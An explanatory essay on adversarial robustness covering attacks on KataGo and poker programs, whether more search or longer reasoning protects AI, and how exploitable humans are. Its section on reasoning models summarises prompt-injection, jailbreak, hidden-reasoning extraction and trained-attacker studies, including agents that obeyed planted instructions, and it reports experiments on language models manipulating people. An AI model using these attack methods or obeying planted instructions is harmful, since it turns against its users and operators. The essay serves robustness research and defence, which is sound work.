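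In January 2019 the professional player MaNa beat an early version of AlphaStar, DeepMind's StarCraft II program. MaNa kept flying a few units to the edge of AlphaStar's base, and each time AlphaStar turned its main army around to deal with them. This looks like a real blind spot, because a human would soon have left a small force at home. But MaNa was a top professional, and AlphaStar wasn't superhuman. Even a later version, which ranked above 99.8% of active human players, was weaker than the best professionals.

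### Poker and Stratego

The best counterexample to the pattern in Go comes from poker. Many poker programs use counterfactual regret minimization (CFR), an algorithm that aims directly at unexploitable play. The program plays against itself and, at each decision, keeps a running total of how much better each alternative would have done than what it actually did. That total is the alternative's regret. The program then chooses each action with a probability proportional to its regret, ignoring any that are negative:

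P(a) = max(R(a), 0) / sum of max(R(b), 0) over all actions b

If raising has a regret of 30, calling 10 and folding −5, the program will raise 75% of the time, call 25% and never fold. In a two-player zero-sum game such as heads-up (one-on-one) poker, the average of all the strategies it has used approaches one that no opponent can exploit.

In 2015 researchers at the University of Alberta used a version of this algorithm to produce Cepheus, a program that plays two-player limit Texas hold'em, in which bet sizes are fixed. Even a perfect opponent would win only about a thousandth of a big blind (the larger of the two forced bets) per hand against it, so no human or adversarial policy can have a meaningful edge over Cepheus, however much computation goes into training the policy.

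Cepheus shows that a program can play at or above the best human level without a serious exploit. This is consistent with the explanation that networks fail in situations that were rare in their training, because limit hold'em has about 10¹⁴ decision points, few enough for the algorithm to work on all of them. Cepheus also learned through a form of self-play, so self-play alone doesn't make a program exploitable.

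The protection weakens in larger games. No-limit hold'em, where players choose the size of their bets, has about 10¹⁶⁰ decision points, so developers usually have CFR solve a simplified version that allows only a few bet sizes and treats similar hands alike. Timbers and colleagues attacked a reconstruction of Slumbot, a strong no-limit program built this way, and won an average of 1.259 big blinds per hand. The reconstruction would have lost less by folding every hand. A player who does that loses an average of 0.75 big blinds per hand, because they alternate between paying the big blind and paying a blind half that size.

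These estimates also depend heavily on the attack. An earlier poker-specific method won 522 or 763 thousandths of a big blind per hand from the original Slumbot, depending on which bets the method could make. When the method could only check or call in the first two rounds of betting, it won about 4,000. A low figure may only mean that the attack was weak.

Slumbot is strong compared with other poker programs, but that doesn't show it is superhuman. Libratus would be a better test because it beat top professionals at no-limit hold'em in 2017. But its developers never released it, so outside researchers can't train an adversary against it.

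Stratego, in which players hide the identity of their pieces, has a game tree about 10¹⁷⁵ times larger than Go's. DeepMind's Stratego program, DeepNash, is designed to learn unexploitable play without first solving a simplified version of the game. It reached the level of top human experts, so it is a promising target for exploits, though it is not clearly superhuman.

### Better targets and advance predictions

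KataGo remains the clearest case of a superhuman program that loses to a weak opponent, and the other Go programs that share its flaw were trained in nearly the same way. Attacking a superhuman program trained differently, such as with a league or toward equilibrium play, would separate the effects of the training method from those of capability. If an attacker with a tenth of the victim's training compute won most of its games against such a program, self-play would look less important as a cause of the flaw. If several good attackers failed, developers would have a defense worth copying.

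The same method could be used for a narrower test in chess. Leela Chess Zero is an open program modeled on AlphaZero, and databases give the result of perfect play for every chess position with seven or fewer pieces, so researchers could identify the program's errors in those endgames with certainty. They would first need a better attacker than the one built by Timbers and colleagues, which scored only about 90% at chess against an opponent that moved at random. If that attacker failed against a strong engine, the failure would be weak evidence that the engine is robust.

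Researchers could also learn more from each attack by asking people to predict the result beforehand. Before the Go project, people told Gleave that a flaw was either very unlikely or too obvious to be worth demonstrating, and he later wished he had surveyed them, even informally.

The two groups may not have been answering the same question. Perfect play at Go is out of reach, so the people who said KataGo obviously had weak spots were right. It was much less clear that a small team could find one that still worked when KataGo used tree search. Gleave had thought that flaws were very likely but had been unsure how easy they would be to find. Search finds the best move if it can run forever, and there was evidence that more training data makes image classifiers more robust. After the experiments, Gleave expected robustness to improve less with scale than he had before.

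A useful prediction would specify the victim, its search budget, the attacker's compute and the win rate that counts as success. For example, a forecaster could give the probability that an adversary trained with 1% of the compute used to train KataGo's newest transformer will win half of 1,000 games against it at 4,096 visits. Predictions for several games would also test explanations of why these programs are vulnerable. If rare situations are the main cause, it should take little compute to find exploits against superhuman programs in chess and no-limit poker as well as Go. If ordinary self-play is to blame, programs trained by other methods should be much harder to exploit.

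## Does more search or longer reasoning protect an AI?

A Go program whose network misjudges a position can discover the mistake by looking ahead before it moves. Many people hope that language models that reason in writing before they answer can likewise catch some of their own errors. This appeals to developers because they could make a system safer by increasing the amount of computation it uses, without having to predict new attacks. Inference-time computation is the computation a system does while choosing a move or answering, rather than during training.

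### Where tree search gets stuck

With unlimited time, tree search would remove every blind spot. Go has fixed rules and a definite end, so a search that followed every continuation to the final score would not need the network's estimates. But Go has about 10¹⁷² possible positions, so a real search examines only a tiny fraction of them. It uses the network to select which positions to examine and to evaluate the ones where it stops.

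Search fails to correct the network's mistake when the network repeats it at every position along a line of play. Suppose KataGo must defend its ring now, but the network puts its winning chances at 99% whether it defends or plays elsewhere. The danger shows up only after eight more moves, and the network rates every position before then at 99% too, so nothing steers the search toward the moves that punish playing elsewhere.

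Reaching that line once changes little. If the search has examined 1,000 positions beyond the careless move, and 10 of them show the ring captured and a winning chance of 1%, the average is

(990 × 0.99 + 10 × 0.01) / 1,000 = 0.980

The estimate has dropped from 99% to 98%. The search will now explore the opponent's strong replies more often, which lowers the average further. But KataGo may run out of visits before the careless move looks worse than the alternatives.

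Search needs much more computation to find traps that take more moves to spring. If there are five plausible moves at every turn, there are 15,625 lines of play six moves long and 390,625 lines eight moves long, so two extra moves multiply the work by 25. Tree search is selective and doesn't examine every line, but the computation it needs still tends to multiply with each extra move.

The cyclic adversary appears to have learned to set longer traps. Wang and colleagues compared 25 games that KataGo lost at a low search setting with 25 that it lost at ten million visits per move. An earlier version of the adversary played the low-search games, and a later version, trained against much heavier search, played the others. They counted the moves between KataGo's last chance to save the game and the capture of the ring. The average was 6.4 moves in the low-search games and 8.4 in the high-search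 games. Six of the low-search games had a gap of only three moves, while no high-search game had a gap below five.

### KataGo's losses as search grows

The adversary used 600 visits per move in all of these games against the original KataGo:

| KataGo's visits per move | Games | Adversary's win rate | Approximate 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% | 96–98% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% | 69–90% |
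| 10 million | 50 | 72% | 58–83% |

At the highest setting, ten million visits per move, KataGo examined more than 16,000 positions for each one the adversary examined, and it still lost nearly three games in four. That much search takes over an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware. ELF OpenGo used about a hundredth as much against professionals.

KataGo lost less often when it searched more, but better judgment may not be the only reason. The adversary predicts KataGo's replies from the network alone, so its predictions get worse as KataGo searches more. In 50 games against KataGo at a million visits, the adversary lost nine. Pelrine found that in five of those nine, it had already trapped a ring and then made a mistake that let KataGo escape. When the team had the adversary simulate some of KataGo's search as well, it found the winning move in all five positions. Two needed only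 10 simulated visits, and one needed 100,000. If the adversary had won those five games, its win rate would have been 92%.

Wang and colleagues therefore also tested KataGo's judgment directly. They took ten games that it had lost at 1,600 visits and went back to its last chance to win each one. KataGo preferred a winning move in two of the ten positions with 5,000 visits, five with 50,000, and eight with 500,000. So more search does improve KataGo's judgment of ring positions, at least those from games it lost with less search.

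The results were worse for traps that had beaten KataGo when it was already searching heavily. The team took five positions from games it had lost at a million visits and gave it a billion visits to find the right move. It chose a losing move in all five.

### How much search would be enough?

A rough extrapolation is possible if win rates are converted to log-odds, a scale on which they can keep falling at a steady rate without going below zero percent. For a win rate p,

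log-odds = ln(p / (1 − p))

The adversary's win rates of 97.3%, 82% and 72% correspond to log-odds of 3.59, 1.52 and 0.94. The log-odds fell by 2.64 as KataGo's search grew from 4,096 to ten million visits, an average of 0.78 for every tenfold increase.

A win rate of 1% for the attacker corresponds to log-odds of −4.60, which is 5.54 below the last measured value. If each further tenfold increase in visits lowered the log-odds by 0.78, KataGo would need about 7.1 more such increases, bringing it to roughly 10¹⁴ visits per move. On hardware that takes an hour for ten million visits, each move would take more than a thousand years.

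The estimate is very uncertain because the 72% comes from only 50 games. Replacing it with 58% or 83%, the ends of its range, changes the estimate to about 10¹² or more than 10¹⁷ visits. The games don't even show that KataGo did better at ten million visits than at one million, since the difference between 36 and 41 losses could easily be luck.

The trend might also change. Losses could fall abruptly once the search is deep enough to expose most of the adversary's traps, as happened with the pass attack between 8 and 32 visits. They could also fall more slowly, or rise, if someone trained the adversary further against heavier search, since it had never trained against more than 131,072 visits per move. The extrapolation assumes that neither program changes, and the adversary would take fewer resources to improve.

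### Inference-compute robustness

Tseng and colleagues define a program's inference-compute robustness against an adversary as how quickly its win rate rises when it computes for longer during play. Their overall measure is the slowest rise against any adversary in a chosen set. For comparison, they measure how quickly extra search raises the program's win rate against a copy of itself with a fixed search budget. The program lacks this kind of robustness if its win rate rises much more slowly against an adversary than against the copy.

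The log-odds scale makes it possible to compare attacks that the team tested over different ranges of search:

| KataGo network | Attack | Adversary's win rate | Fall in log-odds per tenfold increase in search |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | Original cyclic | 97% at 4,096 visits, 72% at 10 million | 0.8 |
| December 2023 | New cyclic | 65% at 4,096, 27% at 65,536 | 1.3 |
| May 2024 | New cyclic | 75% at 4,096, 56% at 65,536 | 0.7 |
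| After nine rounds of attack and defense | Last of the nine cyclic | 59% at 4,096, 42% at 65,536 | 0.6 |
| After nine rounds of attack and defense | Atari | 81% at 512, 4% at 4,096 | 5.1 |

The atari attack is also a ring attack, but search defeats it easily. It is named for the way the adversary leaves many of its own stones in atari, meaning with only one liberty left. KataGo's mistake is to fill in its own last liberty, so it doesn't have to look far ahead to see the capture. Search weakens the gift attack for the same reason.

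The punishment is harder for search to find in the other ring attacks in the table. Tseng and colleagues found that none of their defended programs improved as quickly with extra search against the strongest adversaries as they would against an ordinary opponent. The ring attack on the vision transformer also still worked when the program searched heavily.

### Language models that reason before answering

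A reasoning model is a language model trained to write intermediate steps, often hidden from the user, before answering. Developers can adjust the length of this reasoning, much as KataGo's users can change the number of visits.

The most encouraging evidence comes from OpenAI. In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) attacked two of the company's first reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, at different levels of reasoning. They didn't train the models to resist the attacks, and in the text experiments they gave the models no special warning.

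In one group of tasks, the model had to solve a mathematics problem and ignore everything between two markers, where the attacker could write anything. The attacker tried to make the model answer 42, add 1 to the correct answer, or multiply it by 7. Some attacks filled the space with a long series of examples of a model giving the wrong answer. In others, a second language model made up to 25 attempts and learned from each failure. For a given amount of effort by the attacker, the attacks' success rate generally fell toward zero as the target model reasoned longer.

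The same thing happened when the model had to answer a question using a web page that contained planted instructions. Longer reasoning reduced the attack's success rate to zero in most settings. It also helped against a collection of known jailbreaks, and in nearly all the tests where the attacker could optimize the model's numerical inputs directly, which ordinary users can't do.

The benefit was not always steady. When the attacker wanted the model to multiply the answer by 7, a little extra reasoning made the attack more successful, probably because the model needed some reasoning to carry out the instruction. Still more reasoning then made the attack fail.

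Longer reasoning helped less in two other cases. With adversarial images, the model's accuracy improved but leveled off, and attacks still succeeded 39% of the time at the highest level of reasoning shown, down from 46% at first. When an attacker could freely rephrase requests for harmful information, it usually succeeded within a few attempts at every level of reasoning.

Zaremba and colleagues attribute the second result to unclear rules. An attacker can rephrase a harmful request as a general question with an innocent purpose, and the answer may then break no policy even though an automated grader counts it as a failure. That explanation is plausible for their examples, but it should reassure developers only a little, because real policies contain gray areas and attackers will look for the ones that help them.

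The group also had 40 people attack o1-preview who did not know how much reasoning it was using. They needed an average of 11.0 attempts per success at the lowest of five reasoning levels and 22.6 at the highest, but the three middle levels barely differed. Prompts that had worked at one level succeeded 36% of the time when reused at the lowest level and 19% at the highest. Going from the lowest level to the highest roughly doubled the effort an attack took, which is useful but far from enough to make attacks impractical.

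### When longer reasoning fails or backfires

Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, repeated the test on 12 open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. (This is a different Wu from KataGo's developer.) They tested reasoning lengths from 100 to 16,000 tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write), cutting a model off when it reached the set length and prompting it to continue if it stopped early.

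Longer reasoning again helped when the rule was explicit. QwQ-32B ignored planted instructions about 35% of the time with the shortest reasoning and 75% with the longest. It kept a secret contained in its instructions about 60% of the time with the shortest reasoning and 80% with the longest. Reasoning length made little difference for openly harmful requests, and Qwen3-8B refused about 70% of them at every length.

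Those figures count only the final answer. When Wu and colleagues counted anything unsafe in the reasoning itself, longer reasoning made every kind of attack more successful. If each token has an independent chance p of revealing something it shouldn't, the chance that this happens at least once in L tokens is

1 − (1 − p)^L

If p is 1 in 10,000, the probability is 1% for 100 tokens and 80% for 16,000. In the experiment, one model's resistance to planted instructions fell from about 90% to below 20% by this measure.

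How much this matters depends on what the attacker wants. If a secret appears in visible reasoning, the attacker has it even if the final answer leaves it out. But an attacker who wants an agent to send money gains nothing if the agent mentions the instruction while reasoning and then ignores it. Hiding the reasoning helps protect secrets, though in a 2025 competition people extracted hidden reasoning from o1-preview and o1-mini at least ten times each in fewer than 8,000 attempts.

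Hiding a model's reasoning does not help if the model can act while it is still reasoning. When Wu and colleagues let models call simulated tools partway through their reasoning, one model's resistance to unsafe calls fell from 100% to about 87% as its reasoning limit rose from 100 to 8,000 tokens. Agents with real tools may behave differently.

Jia, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Window Is in the Reasoning*, compared agents with reasoning switched on and off in the same 117 simulated banking situations. The agent had just read a planted instruction that posed as a message from the user. These are the shares of runs in which it went on to obey:

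| Model | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 60% | 38% |
| Qwen3-14B | 94% | 69% |
| Llama-3.1-Nemotron-Nano-8B | 6% | 51% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 44% | 66% |

Reasoning protected two of the models and made the other two much easier to attack. Jia and colleagues suggest that reasoning lets an agent weigh two requests that both seem to come from the user, and that the agent can then choose either one.

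To find out when that happens, they replayed each episode up to the point where the agent read the instruction, then let it continue several times. Across a larger set of tasks, when Qwen3-8B didn't reason, 91% of the variation in whether it obeyed was already fixed at that point, compared with only 62% when it reasoned. The reasoning therefore changed what the agent did, rather than just describing a decision already made.

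With reasoning turned on, two runs of the same task ended differently in up to 35% of cases, so a study that runs each task only once can easily show a small effect in the wrong direction.

Two other studies from 2026 found that reasoning made models less safe:

- In *Does Deeper Reasoning Compromise Alignment? (2026)*, the measured rate of alignment failure on slightly altered inputs rose to 20.8% with 2,048 tokens of reasoning and 33.1% with 4,096.
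- *Towards Safer Large Reasoning Models by Promoting Safety Decision-Making before Chain-of-Thought Generation (2026)* reports that attacks on three DeepSeek-R1 models succeeded least often with reasoning switched off. Merely shortening the reasoning did little against the more adaptive attacks.

Part of the explanation may be what the models reason about. *RAPO (2026)* reports that models devoted a larger share of their reasoning to safety when they refused an attack than when they gave in. This doesn't prove that reasoning about safety causes refusals, because a model already on course to refuse will write more about safety anyway. But if it does, that would help explain why adding tokens has no consistent effect, since a model can use them either to examine a suspicious request or to work out how to fulfill it.

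The closest parallel to the attack on KataGo is in *Climbing the Hill*, where Yin, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model to attack much stronger ones. As in Go, training directly against the final target failed because the attacker never won, so they started with an easier target and moved up to harder ones. With ten tries per task, the trained attacker succeeded in 45.0% of tasks against GPT-5.6 Terra at medium reasoning effort, whereas the small model had found no successful attacks before training. A reasoning model can therefore withstand every attempt by an untrained attacker and still lose often to a trained one.

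### How written reasoning differs from tree search

KataGo's search uses the actual rules of Go, so each move it tries leads to exactly the board that would arise in the game, and the score of a finished game is certain. Errors come only from the network's guesses, and a deeper search depends on them less.

A language model has no such simulator when it considers what will happen if it follows an instruction in an email. It relies on what it learned in training both to predict the consequences and to judge them. A longer argument can repeat the original mistake, and no length guarantees a correct answer. In *Consistency of Large Reasoning Models Under Multi-Turn Attacks*, Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026) found that nine leading reasoning models mostly withstood repeated pressure better than ordinary models, but misleading suggestions worked on all nine. Long reasoning also made the models overconfident,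 so a defense that relied on their confidence failed.

A Go opponent can influence KataGo's search only through the position on the board, and cannot reduce the number of visits or add a false result to the search tree. But a language model reasons in the same stream of text that contains the attacker's input, and each new step depends on everything before it. *I Think, Therefore I Attack* (Illendula, Livingston and colleagues, 2026) showed that outside text resembling a model's own reasoning can steer an agent in cases where the same request in ordinary wording never succeeds.

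Attackers can also try to change how much a model reasons. Zaremba and colleagues found a prompt that made o1-mini reason less, which made it easier to attack, though o1-preview mostly resisted. At all but the lowest setting, attacks also succeeded more often in the 5% of runs with the longest reasoning than in runs of typical length. In some of these long runs, the model seemed to be stuck in an unproductive loop. An operator can at least watch for unusually short or long runs.

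Written reasoning has one advantage over KataGo's search. KataGo can only compare moves, but a model that reasons in writing can question the situation itself, for example by noticing that a web page has no authority to give it orders. How often a model does this depends heavily on its training.

### When extra computation helps

McDonald, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Get RICH or Die Scaling*, propose that extra computation protects a model mainly when its training has prepared it for the kind of input the attacker uses. They tested this on models that answer questions about images. One model gained little from longer reasoning on adversarial images. After they retrained its image-processing component to resist such attacks, the same increase in reasoning helped considerably.

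One example was an altered picture of a weevil, a beetle with a long snout. The retrained model mentioned the snout 28 times in its reasoning. The original model mentioned it four times, concluded that it was absent and gave the wrong answer. More reasoning could not correct a model that had initially misread the picture, just as more visits often fail to correct KataGo when its network misjudges the ring.

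The Go results fit this idea only in part. After KataGo had nine rounds of training against ring attacks, extra search almost eliminated its losses to the atari attack. But the same network gained little from extra search against the last of the nine adversaries. The training helped, and so did having the consequences of a mistake come soon enough for the search to find them.

Longer reasoning protects a language model best when the rule is clear, the model can interpret the input correctly, and the attacker can't see or write into the reasoning. OpenAI's arithmetic and web-page tests came close to those conditions, and attacks on them mostly stopped working. A developer can also save the longest reasoning for decisions where a mistake would be serious, such as whether to make a large payment.

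An attacker who is free to practice still needs less computation overall. Once the attacker finds a method that works despite the defender's extra computation, they can reuse it, but the defender has to repeat that computation for every move or answer. In Go, such a method let a program searching 600 positions per move beat one searching ten million.

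## How exploitable are human experts?

Some people argue that a certain amount of brittleness in AI is tolerable because humans have blind spots too. In *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems*, FAR AI agrees that humans have blind spots. Although humans evolved among others who tried to manipulate them, some cult members have lost their possessions, freedom and even their lives. People may also have weaknesses like KataGo's that nobody has found, because experiments on humans are expensive and researchers know little about how the brain works.

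But this excuses KataGo only if skilled people also lose to novices through mistakes that an amateur would have avoided.

### The definition of human-robustness

Tseng and colleagues define robustness in a way that makes the comparison with humans more exact. They imagine an all-knowing observer who watches a system work and can hand some of its decisions to a human of ordinary skill. The system is human-robust in a given environment if there is no moment at which that human, without hindsight, would consistently and intentionally get a substantially better result than the system.

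The phrase "ordinary skill" comes from patent law, where it means normal knowledge of a field, but not genius. Researchers can set a stricter or looser standard by comparing against other people, from laypeople to world champions.

The observer tells the amateur only when to overrule KataGo, because the amateur couldn't judge this alone. That would require foreseeing KataGo's failures or playing better than it does throughout the game. An amateur who had already seen how the game ended would know when to step in, but would also know what to play, making the test too easy.

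Even the timing of the handover is a hint, though. Chess players often solve puzzles they would have missed during a game, because they know there is something to find. An experimenter could weaken the hint by also handing over decisions at many moments when nothing is wrong.

"Consistently" excludes lucky guesses, and researchers can choose how often the human must succeed. "Intentionally" excludes good moves made for bad reasons. For example, some Go beginners rush to capture stones that are already dead. This wastes moves, but it can accidentally stop an attack that relies on those stones. The beginners would lose that protection as they improved.

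A "substantially better" result in Go can mean winning instead of losing. A stricter definition would also count any intervention that improves the final score by more than about five points.

The definition has to name an environment because no program could pass in every imaginable one. For instance, an overwhelmingly strong opponent might beat every program but resign whenever it detected a human. For Go, Tseng and colleagues consider opponents that someone could train with a reasonable amount of compute and gray-box access.

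KataGo fails this test. In the game described at the start, the observer could call in an amateur shortly before move 189 to save the ring, then hand the game back to KataGo. Against the gift attack, the amateur would not offer the two stones. Against the atari attack, almost any other move would work.

A system could pass the test and still be easy to exploit if ordinary people would fall for the same tricks. Passing is therefore less reassuring the more easily people can be fooled.

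### Adversaries trained to steer people

*Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making* (Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan, 2020) describes an attack on people that closely resembles the one on KataGo. People respond too slowly to play as many games as an adversary needs for training, so the researchers trained a small neural network to imitate the choices of 484 people doing an ordinary version of a task. They froze this network, trained an adversary against it, and then tested the adversary on 157 other people.

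In the task, people repeatedly chose between two squares, and each choice paid either one cent or nothing. Before each choice, the adversary decided which squares would pay. It was trying to make people prefer one square, but it had to assign exactly 25 rewards to each over the whole task. People chose the target square 70% of the time, compared with the 50% that equal rewards might suggest. The adversary tended to assign the target square's rewards when people were likely to choose it, and used up the other square's rewards when they weren't likely to choose that one.

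People's choices were reasonable, since they favored the square that had seemed to give rewards more often. A standard learning algorithm chose the target square about as often as people did (73%) when it faced an adversary trained against it. But the two adversaries used different tactics, and in simulations each one's success rate fell below 60% against the other's victim.

In a second task, people had to press a key when they saw a common symbol and hold back when they saw a rare one. An adversary raised the average number of errors in 350 trials from 9.5 to 11.7 by reordering the symbols.

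The third task was a ten-round investment game. In each round, a person could hand over up to 20 units of money, which the experimenters tripled, and the adversary decided how much to return. An adversary trained to maximize its own earnings repaid generously at first to win trust, then cut its repayments sharply and returned nothing in the last round. It earned significantly more than a partner that repaid at random.

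People were less exploitable in these tasks than KataGo was against the cyclic adversary, but the adversaries were trained only against a rough model of their victims. In the first task, the adversary steered the model 76% of the time and real people 70%. A more accurate model might reveal stronger exploits. The victims were also online workers earning small sums in unfamiliar tasks, so the results don't show how easily someone could exploit experts in their own field.

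### Images that mislead machines and people

Researchers can also look for human blind spots by testing whether images made to fool machines also mislead people. In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) altered photographs so that ten image classifiers would misidentify them, for example by mistaking a cat for a dog. They showed 38 people the altered photographs, each for about a fifteenth of a second.

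People made more mistakes on these photographs than on unaltered ones. They also made more mistakes than when the same alteration was added upside down, so the damage to the image can't easily explain the effect. In some trials people had to choose between two wrong answers, such as calling an airplane a cat or a dog, and they chose the answer that the alteration favored more often than chance would predict. People with unlimited time generally weren't fooled.

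Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023), in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, found a weaker effect when people had no time limit. They showed people two slightly different versions of a photograph and asked, for example, which looked more like a cat, even though neither showed one. When the alterations changed each pixel by no more than 2 steps on a scale of 0 to 255, the smallest change tested, people chose the version altered toward the named category 52% of the time.

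A neural network not used to design the alterations chose it 85.3% of the time. That is 35.3 percentage points above chance, about 18 times the 2-point effect on people. People also made few mistakes when asked what a single altered image showed, even with larger alterations.

Veerabadran and colleagues suggest several reasons for the difference. People learn from richer experience than a collection of labeled photographs, use their vision for many purposes, and see objects in three dimensions. The human visual system also has many feedback connections, which common image classifiers lack.

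Agreement between people and machines can also depend on how researchers ask the question. *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* re-examined an earlier study that used more obviously artificial images, such as a fluorescent orange curve that a machine had confidently labeled a volcano. The researchers offered people plausible alternatives to "volcano," such as a lighter or a table lamp, instead of an unrelated label. They argue that the agreement is weak and depends on the choice of images and answers.

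These experiments can't show how robust human vision is in the worst case. As Elsayed and colleagues point out, people with unlimited time may really be more robust than machines. But they may instead be highly vulnerable to other images, which researchers can't find by developing attacks on machines.

### Persuasion by language models

Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, tested how easily people with money at stake can be misled in conversation. Participants took a ten-question quiz with two choices per question and earned rewards for correct answers. Some took it alone, while others chatted with a partner who argued for the right answer on some questions and the wrong one on others. The partner was either a person paid to persuade them or Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a language model from 2024.

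People working alone answered 70.2% of the questions correctly. Accuracy fell to 62.4% when a human partner argued for the wrong answer and to 55.1% when Claude did. The participants knew that their partner might be an AI and that the advice might not help.

People became more resistant as the quiz went on, but far from completely resistant. Claude's success in arguing for wrong answers fell by about 1.6 percentage points per question, or about 14 points between the first question and the last. Its success in arguing for right answers did not fall significantly. People who stayed confident in the right answer while Claude argued against it also became more skeptical afterward, following 60.5% of its advice, down from 72.6%.

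*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined earlier studies and found that the average difference in persuasiveness between language models and people was 0.02 standard deviations, which is indistinguishable from zero. The results depended heavily on the model and the setting.

People's beliefs are also easier to change than what they do with their money. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) compares people exposed to a model explicitly steered toward manipulation with a control group. In finance, exposure to the model multiplied the odds that people's beliefs grew stronger by 4.8, but multiplied the odds of the financial behavior it measured by only 1.5. If each outcome had occurred in half the control group, these would have occurred in 83% and 60% of the people exposed to the model, respectively.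 In public policy and health, the effect on financial behavior was small enough to be due to chance.

These models could mislead many people, and later models may be more persuasive. But the participants were ordinary people answering general questions, and the models had not practiced on them millions of times.

### The Carlsen simulator

The simulation of Magnus Carlsen from the LessWrong debate would expose a human champion to the kind of attack used against KataGo. Suppose the simulation plays whatever Carlsen would play in any position, never gets tired, and forgets each game when it ends. An attacker plays millions of games against it in private and then challenges the real Carlsen.

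By the Elo formula, a club player rated 800 points below Carlsen would score about 1% against him. In a 12-game match, the player would score about an eighth of a point and have almost no successes to learn from. In a million simulated games, the same player would score about 10,000 points and could study every win and draw for something to repeat.

Whether a resulting win over the real Carlsen counts as an exploit depends on how the attacker won. If the simulator always gave the same reply in a given position, the attacker could memorize a single winning game and hope that Carlsen repeated every move. Some earlier tricks against Go programs relied on replaying specific sequences, but the cyclic attack works across different games.

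The attacker might instead find a deep trap in one of Carlsen's favorite openings. If most grandmasters would also fall into it, his loss would show little that is unusual about him.

The human equivalent of KataGo's weakness would be a simple threat that Carlsen repeatedly missed, although a club player would have seen it. If an attacker could get Carlsen to miss it in many different games but lost to everyone else, it would count as an exploit by the standards applied to KataGo.

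Champions sometimes make elementary mistakes. In 2006 Vladimir Kramnik, then the world champion, did not notice that the program Deep Fritz was threatening checkmate in one move. A club player in his position would probably have seen the threat, so by a strict reading of the definition even a world champion may not be human-robust. No one knows how to make a champion repeat such a mistake, but researchers have never had a simulated champion on which to search for a way.

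Comparing KataGo's record directly with Carlsen's can't show which of them has more blind spots, because researchers have searched for KataGo's far more thoroughly. The comparison is fairer for deciding which of them to rely on. Attackers can download KataGo and practice on it in private, which they can't do with Carlsen, so KataGo is less safe in practice even if the two have equally many flaws.

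This protection for humans is incomplete. Attackers can sometimes adapt a known method with little practice, as a Go player on FAR AI's team did against Leela Zero after a few games. Better models of human behavior would also give attackers something closer to a simulator to practice on. Dezfouli and colleagues steered people after practicing on a network with at most ten units in its memory layer.

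### Learning, variety and copies

A person who loses to a trick can learn from it immediately, unlike KataGo, whose weights were frozen. But people don't always learn this well. In the quiz experiment, Claude remained persuasive even though its earlier advice had often been wrong.

People also differ from one another more than copies of a model do, since the copies have the same weights and therefore the same flaws. Some quiz takers followed Claude's advice on only 10% of the questions, while others followed it every time.

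Suppose a company has 1,000 clerks who approve payments, and a scam has a 3% chance of fooling each of them. If their mistakes are independent, the scam will fool about 30 clerks, with a standard deviation of √(1,000 × 0.03 × 0.97), or about 5. The company can plan for losses of that size.

Now suppose the company replaces the clerks with 1,000 copies of one model, and there is a 3% chance that the model has the flaw the scam exploits. The expected number of failures is still 30, but the scam will fool either none of the copies or all 1,000. A company that could absorb 30 bad payments might not survive 1,000.

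An attacker with a private copy can also test many scams before using any of them. If 100 scams each have an independent 3% chance of working on the model, the chance that at least one works is

1 − 0.97^100 = 95%

The attacker then uses only the exploit that works. Someone who tried 100 scams on human clerks would probably alert the company long before finding a reliable one.

In practice the contrast is less extreme. A model's answers can vary from one run to the next, so an attack may not fool every copy. People also share many weaknesses. Even the faint bias that Veerabadran and colleagues found was reliable across groups of people. A developer can also correct every copy at once, whereas a company has to retrain its clerks individually. But KataGo's updates show that a correction may stop only the known version of an attack.

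### Three standards for deployment

One possible standard is that an AI system should do no worse than the expert it replaces, since that expert is the real alternative. If a hospital rejected a diagnostic system for making occasional strange mistakes, its doctors' ordinary mistakes might harm more patients than the system would have.

But the comparison depends on how often attacks occur. Suppose an expert gets 2% of ordinary cases and 10% of attacked cases wrong, while an AI system gets 0.5% of ordinary cases and 97% of attacked cases wrong. If *a* is the share of cases that are attacks, the two make equally many errors when

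0.02 × (1 − a) + 0.10 × a = 0.005 × (1 − a) + 0.97 × a

This gives a value for *a* of about 1.7%. The AI system is better below that value, and the expert is better above it. A test before deployment might find almost no attacks, but attackers could push *a* past 1.7% once they found an attack that worked. The comparison also leaves out the risk that all copies fail together.

Another standard is that a system should introduce no new kinds of failure, which is roughly what human-robustness requires. Tseng and colleagues argue that a system that met this standard in every realistic environment would fail only where humans also would. Organizations could then keep relying on safeguards designed for human mistakes, such as a second signature on large payments. A single counterexample can also show that a system doesn't meet the standard.

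However, testing can't prove that a system meets this standard, since the next attacker may find a new exploit. The standard would also rule out a system that prevented thousands of ordinary errors but introduced one strange one. And it would permit a system that was vulnerable to every scam that fools people, even if it handled a million times as many payments as any person could.

The remaining option is an absolute limit on harm, such as FAR AI's standard that a system have no practical exploits that cause a catastrophe. FAR AI explains in *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* that a system could meet this standard even if attackers diverted most of its resources for a while, provided that they did no permanent damage and eventually ran out of exploits. KataGo, used as a practice partner, would easily meet this standard.

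An operator can enforce some limits without finding every flaw in a system, for example by capping payments or requiring a person to approve anything irreversible. But someone has to decide how much harm is acceptable, and some harms, such as leaked secrets, are hard to cap or undo. A strict limit could also rule out a system safer than the people already doing the job.

The limit must cover the combined losses of all copies. With a cap of $500 per payment, 1,000 copies each making 20 fraudulent payments a day would lose $10 million daily. For a widely copied system, a limit on total losses is the most important of these requirements, because it still protects the operator when a new attack makes earlier test results out of date. Within that limit, comparing the system with human experts can help the operator decide whether it is worth using.

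## Training against a learned reward model

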